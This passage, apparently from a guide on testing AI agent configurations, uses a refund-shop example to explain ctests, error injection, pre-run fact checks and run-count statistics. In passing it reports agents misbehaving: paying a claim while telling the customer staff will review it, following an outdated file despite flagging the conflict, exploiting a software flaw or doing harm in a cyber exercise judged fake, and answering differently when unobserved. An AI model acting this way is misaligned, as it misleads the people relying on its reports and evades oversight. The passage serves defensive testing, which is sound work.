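The reviewing model should receive the final text that the harness assembles, the structured settings, and a short policy statement that someone at the shop wrote separately. The sentence about late items in AGENTS.md looks like a reasonable rule until the reviewer compares it with the policy, under which the shop refunds only damaged or missing items. Writing down the policy turns a legal but wrong value into an inconsistency between two texts. The policy statement can also go out of date, so the owner has to reread it whenever the rules change.

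### Tests with the values about to go live

Testing shows how a configuration behaves, which reviewers can only predict. Mature server software already has thousands of tests that its developers wrote to find bugs in the code. Most of these tests use default settings or values written into the test, so they reveal little about the settings in a particular company's files.

Sun and colleagues built a tool that turns such tests into what they call ctests. It works in three steps:

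1. The tool changes how the software reads its configuration, so that each test runs with the values somebody is about to deploy.
2. It finds the settings for which a test assumes a particular value and stops using that test to check those settings.
3. When someone changes a setting, it runs only the tests that use that setting.

In one case, an administrator lowered the maximum number of threads for HBase's web server from 10 to 5. The manual did not mention that a library inside HBase needs more than five. A ctest failed at once because it started the web server with the new value.

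The researchers produced 7,974 ctests for five systems and tried them on 64 real failures. The automatically generated tests detected 51 (80%). Rewriting 11 of the tests by hand raised the total to 62 (97%). The 62 included 11 of the 13 failures in which a valid setting had exposed a bug in the code.

The generated tests missed 300 (28%) of the 1,055 errors that the researchers inserted. In about three-quarters of the misses, either no test triggered the effect of the bad value or no test checked for it. For example, a negative block size made one system compress its data at every step, which slowed it badly, but no test measured speed.

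The researchers also ran ctests on 92 configuration files from public software packages and reported no false alarms. Yet 76 of the 85 values that failed were correct in the package they came from. They failed because the test machine lacked a file or address, or because the tests came from a newer version of the software. For useful results, a deployer therefore has to run the tests with the same software version and environment as the live system.

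Engineers can also write tests for configuration. *Configuration testing for Borg at Google* (SPLASH, 2023) describes a tool that hundreds of engineers use to test their settings for Borg, the system that runs Google's programs across its data centers. In the refund shop, such a test could combine all the settings files and check that the resulting limit is $50.

To build the equivalent of a ctest for its agent, the shop collects past requests for which staff have agreed on the right decision. Before each release, it runs them through the agent with the exact configuration about to go live. A program then checks the payment records rather than the agent's replies, because an agent can pay a claim and then tell the customer that staff will review it.

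A safe test cannot show what the shop's live payment key allows, because it has to use a test account, so the shop has to check that key another way. Ctests likewise cannot check any setting whose value a test fixes in advance.

### Errors inserted on purpose

A deployer can find out whether these checks work by inserting known errors and counting how many the checks catch. *ConfErr* (Keller, Upadhyaya and Candea, 2008) did this for server software. The tool uses models from psychology and linguistics to generate realistic human mistakes, inserts them into configuration files, and profiles which kinds the system handles well or badly. The tests revealed several serious flaws.

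In *ConfTest*, Li, Li and colleagues (2017) inserted errors that depend more on meaning. They sorted settings into detailed types, such as ports, file paths and time limits, and wrote down what each type requires. For a web server's port, their tool tries 80.5, −1 and 65536, which break rules of format and range. It also tries 53, a valid port that another program is already using.

They inserted 1,069 errors into the web server Apache, the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL, and the software installer Yum:

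| What happened | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The system passed every test and reported nothing | 42% |
| The system failed a test and identified the bad setting | 41% |
| The system failed a test without identifying the bad setting | 15% |
| The system passed every test but reported a problem | 1% |

Some of the errors in the first row were harmless. PostgreSQL, for example, accepts a setting with or without an equals sign. Others were probably latent errors that no test triggered.

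ConfTest found bad reactions to 25% of the errors it inserted, compared with 9% for ConfErr. Li and colleagues report this as nearly three times as many bad reactions, but that ratio applies to the rates; the counts were 124 and 57. The difference in rates shows that a score depends heavily on which errors the tester chooses. Software catches many typos, so a tester who inserts only those will overestimate how well the software handles mistakes.

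The refund shop can do the same with its own past errors by inserting them one at a time into a copy of the configuration that uses a test account.

| Inserted error | What should catch it | What would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| `refund_limt_usd: 50` | The schema | Ordinary test requests, because the agent still asks staff |
| "damaged, late or not at all" | A reviewer who has the shop's policy | The schema |
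| `holiday.md` with its $100 rule | A reviewer, or many $80 test requests | A single $80 test request |
| A payment key that allows more than its name suggests | A question to the payment company | The schema, the reviewer and ordinary test requests |

If the shop inserts 20 errors into its configuration and its checks catch 14, the six missed errors show where it needs another check. The shop should also run the checks several times on the unchanged configuration to count false alarms, because a checker that always warns would catch all 20.

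An agent may notice an inserted error and still act on it, so testers should record what it reports separately from what it does. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code reported almost all the conflicts but usually followed the outdated file, so counting only its reports would have given it a nearly perfect score.

A tester can also put the error in the task. Since its incidents, Anthropic has added a deliberately misconfigured cybersecurity exercise to its pre-release tests. The exercise has no solution within its permitted scope, so the right response is to stop and report the problem. Anthropic had not previously tested an exercise that combined this fault with mixed signs of whether the environment was real, and it expects other gaps remain in its tests.

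A deployer can test an agent's behaviour on a small scale. A shop, for example, could delete an order from its test records and then send the agent a complaint about that order. The agent should tell staff that it cannot find the order. If it instead refunds the amount the customer mentions, the shop knows it can't rely on the agent to handle missing data safely.

The number of test runs grows quickly. *Challenges and Opportunities* (2021), a study of error injection in server software, describes running each test case with each inserted error. An agent's behaviour also varies between runs, so each combination needs several. With 20 errors, 30 requests and 10 runs of each combination, the shop would need 6,000 runs. The shop can reduce this number by pairing each error only with the requests it should affect.

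### Claims checked against the facts

A prompt often contains statements of fact that a program can test. If the prompt for a cyber exercise states that the model has no internet access, a program can try to open an outside connection from the same machine just before the run, and block the agent from starting if the connection succeeds. This check would probably have caught the false statement in Anthropic's exercises.

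Li and colleagues list similar facts for server settings. A path should exist, the machine should be able to reach a web address, no other program should be using the port, and a memory limit should not exceed the memory available. For agents, the list has to come partly from prose:

| Statement in the agent's text | Check before the run | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|
| "You have no internet access." | Try several outside addresses, by name and by number, and through any proxy | Every attempt fails |
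| "No real money moves." | Ask the payment company which account the key opens | It is a test account |
| "The payment program holds refunds over $50." | Request $51 through the same program, connected to a test account | The program holds the money |
| "Use the abort command if the task is impossible." | Run the command in a trial session | The session ends |

A test of whether an agent can reach an outside address has to run inside the agent's own sandbox, because a test from an employee's laptop shows only what the laptop can reach. A failed connection proves little if the address happens to be down, so the test should also try the same address from a machine known to be online.

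The facts can change after the agent starts. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to change a firewall rule. For long runs, the program should repeat the check at intervals and stop the agent if the result changes.

A check must do no harm. PCHECK replaced risky instructions with harmless equivalents. Similarly, the shop should ask the payment company about a key's permissions instead of trying a large transfer. Lian and colleagues propose having a language model write scripts that test the environment, for example by opening a file named in the configuration. Somebody should read any such script before it runs with real credentials. A model could also list the factual claims in a prompt, since people tend to overlook them in a long file.

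Such checks cannot verify every statement. A program can test whether a key opens a test account, but not whether "most customers are honest". Trying to connect reveals only the routes that are already open, so it would not have found the software flaw that OpenAI's models exploited.

### How many runs a test needs

Because an agent's behavior varies, one correct run proves little. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is:

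```
(1 − p)ⁿ
```

If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of seeing none is then 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

| Failure rate | Chance that 20 runs show no failure | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs roughly three divided by the failure rate runs. Conversely, if 299 runs produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs in total, with no second failure, to support the same conclusion.

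Suppose AGENTS.md prohibits refunds for items that merely arrived late, but the refund agent grants them in 1% of such requests. The shop tests 20 requests about late items, and the agent handles all 20 correctly. Even with the fault, the chance of that result was 82%. If the shop receives 100 such requests a month, the agent will make one wrong payment a month on average.

The 299 runs all have to be about late items, because requests about broken mugs don't test this rule. They should also vary as real requests do. For example, the agent might fail whenever a customer mentions a birthday and never otherwise. If one request in a hundred mentions a birthday, the overall failure rate is 1%, but a tester who sends the same message 299 times will see either no failures or 299. The shop should also clear the agent's saved notes between runs so that one run can't influence the next.

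Comparing two configurations takes far more runs than finding one failure. If a new sentence in AGENTS.md doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the shop would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Small shops will rarely run that many tests. They can learn more from each run by choosing difficult requests, such as a late item that the customer also calls "ruined". They will find the fault sooner, but the failure rate they measure will be higher than in ordinary use.

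Testing is a poor defense against rare disasters. If an agent with a full-access key would empty the shop's account once in 100,000 requests, a tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Replacing the key with a restricted one takes a few minutes and prevents the transfer however the model behaves. The shop should use limits to prevent the largest losses and spend its test runs on judgments that ordinary code can't make, such as whether a photo shows real damage.

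### Models that suspect a test

The arithmetic relies on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in use, which it may not do if the model can tell the two apart. The models that did harm in Anthropic's simulated exercise had treated it as fake, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems. A model that would stop if it recognized a real target could behave worse in such a test than in use.

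Tests can also understate the failure rate if a model is more careful when it expects someone to examine its behavior. Some evidence suggests that observation affects how models respond. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm after being told that no outside observer would see its answers. A failure rate from tests can therefore be too high or too low, and more runs will not correct it because every run has the same bias.

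The refund shop can at least avoid telling the model that it is being tested. Its test configuration contains the line "This is a test copy of the shop. No real money moves", which implies that mistakes are harmless. For its final tests, the shop should use the live configuration unchanged. The schema requires a live configuration to name the live key, so on the test machine the shop stores a test key under the name `vault/payments-live`. Before the first request, a program confirms that this key opens the test account.

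The model then reads a false statement that the shop is live. This is much safer than the opposite error, because no money moves whatever the model does. The shop should also use real past requests, with names changed, and spread them over realistic dates, because two hundred complaints arriving in the same minute would clearly look like a test.

Even then, the model may detect something the shop has overlooked. After release, staff can compare the agent's live decisions with its decisions on similar test requests. If the agent asked for a photo in 95% of the tests but does so in only 70% of comparable live cases, the test results no longer support keeping the configuration in use.
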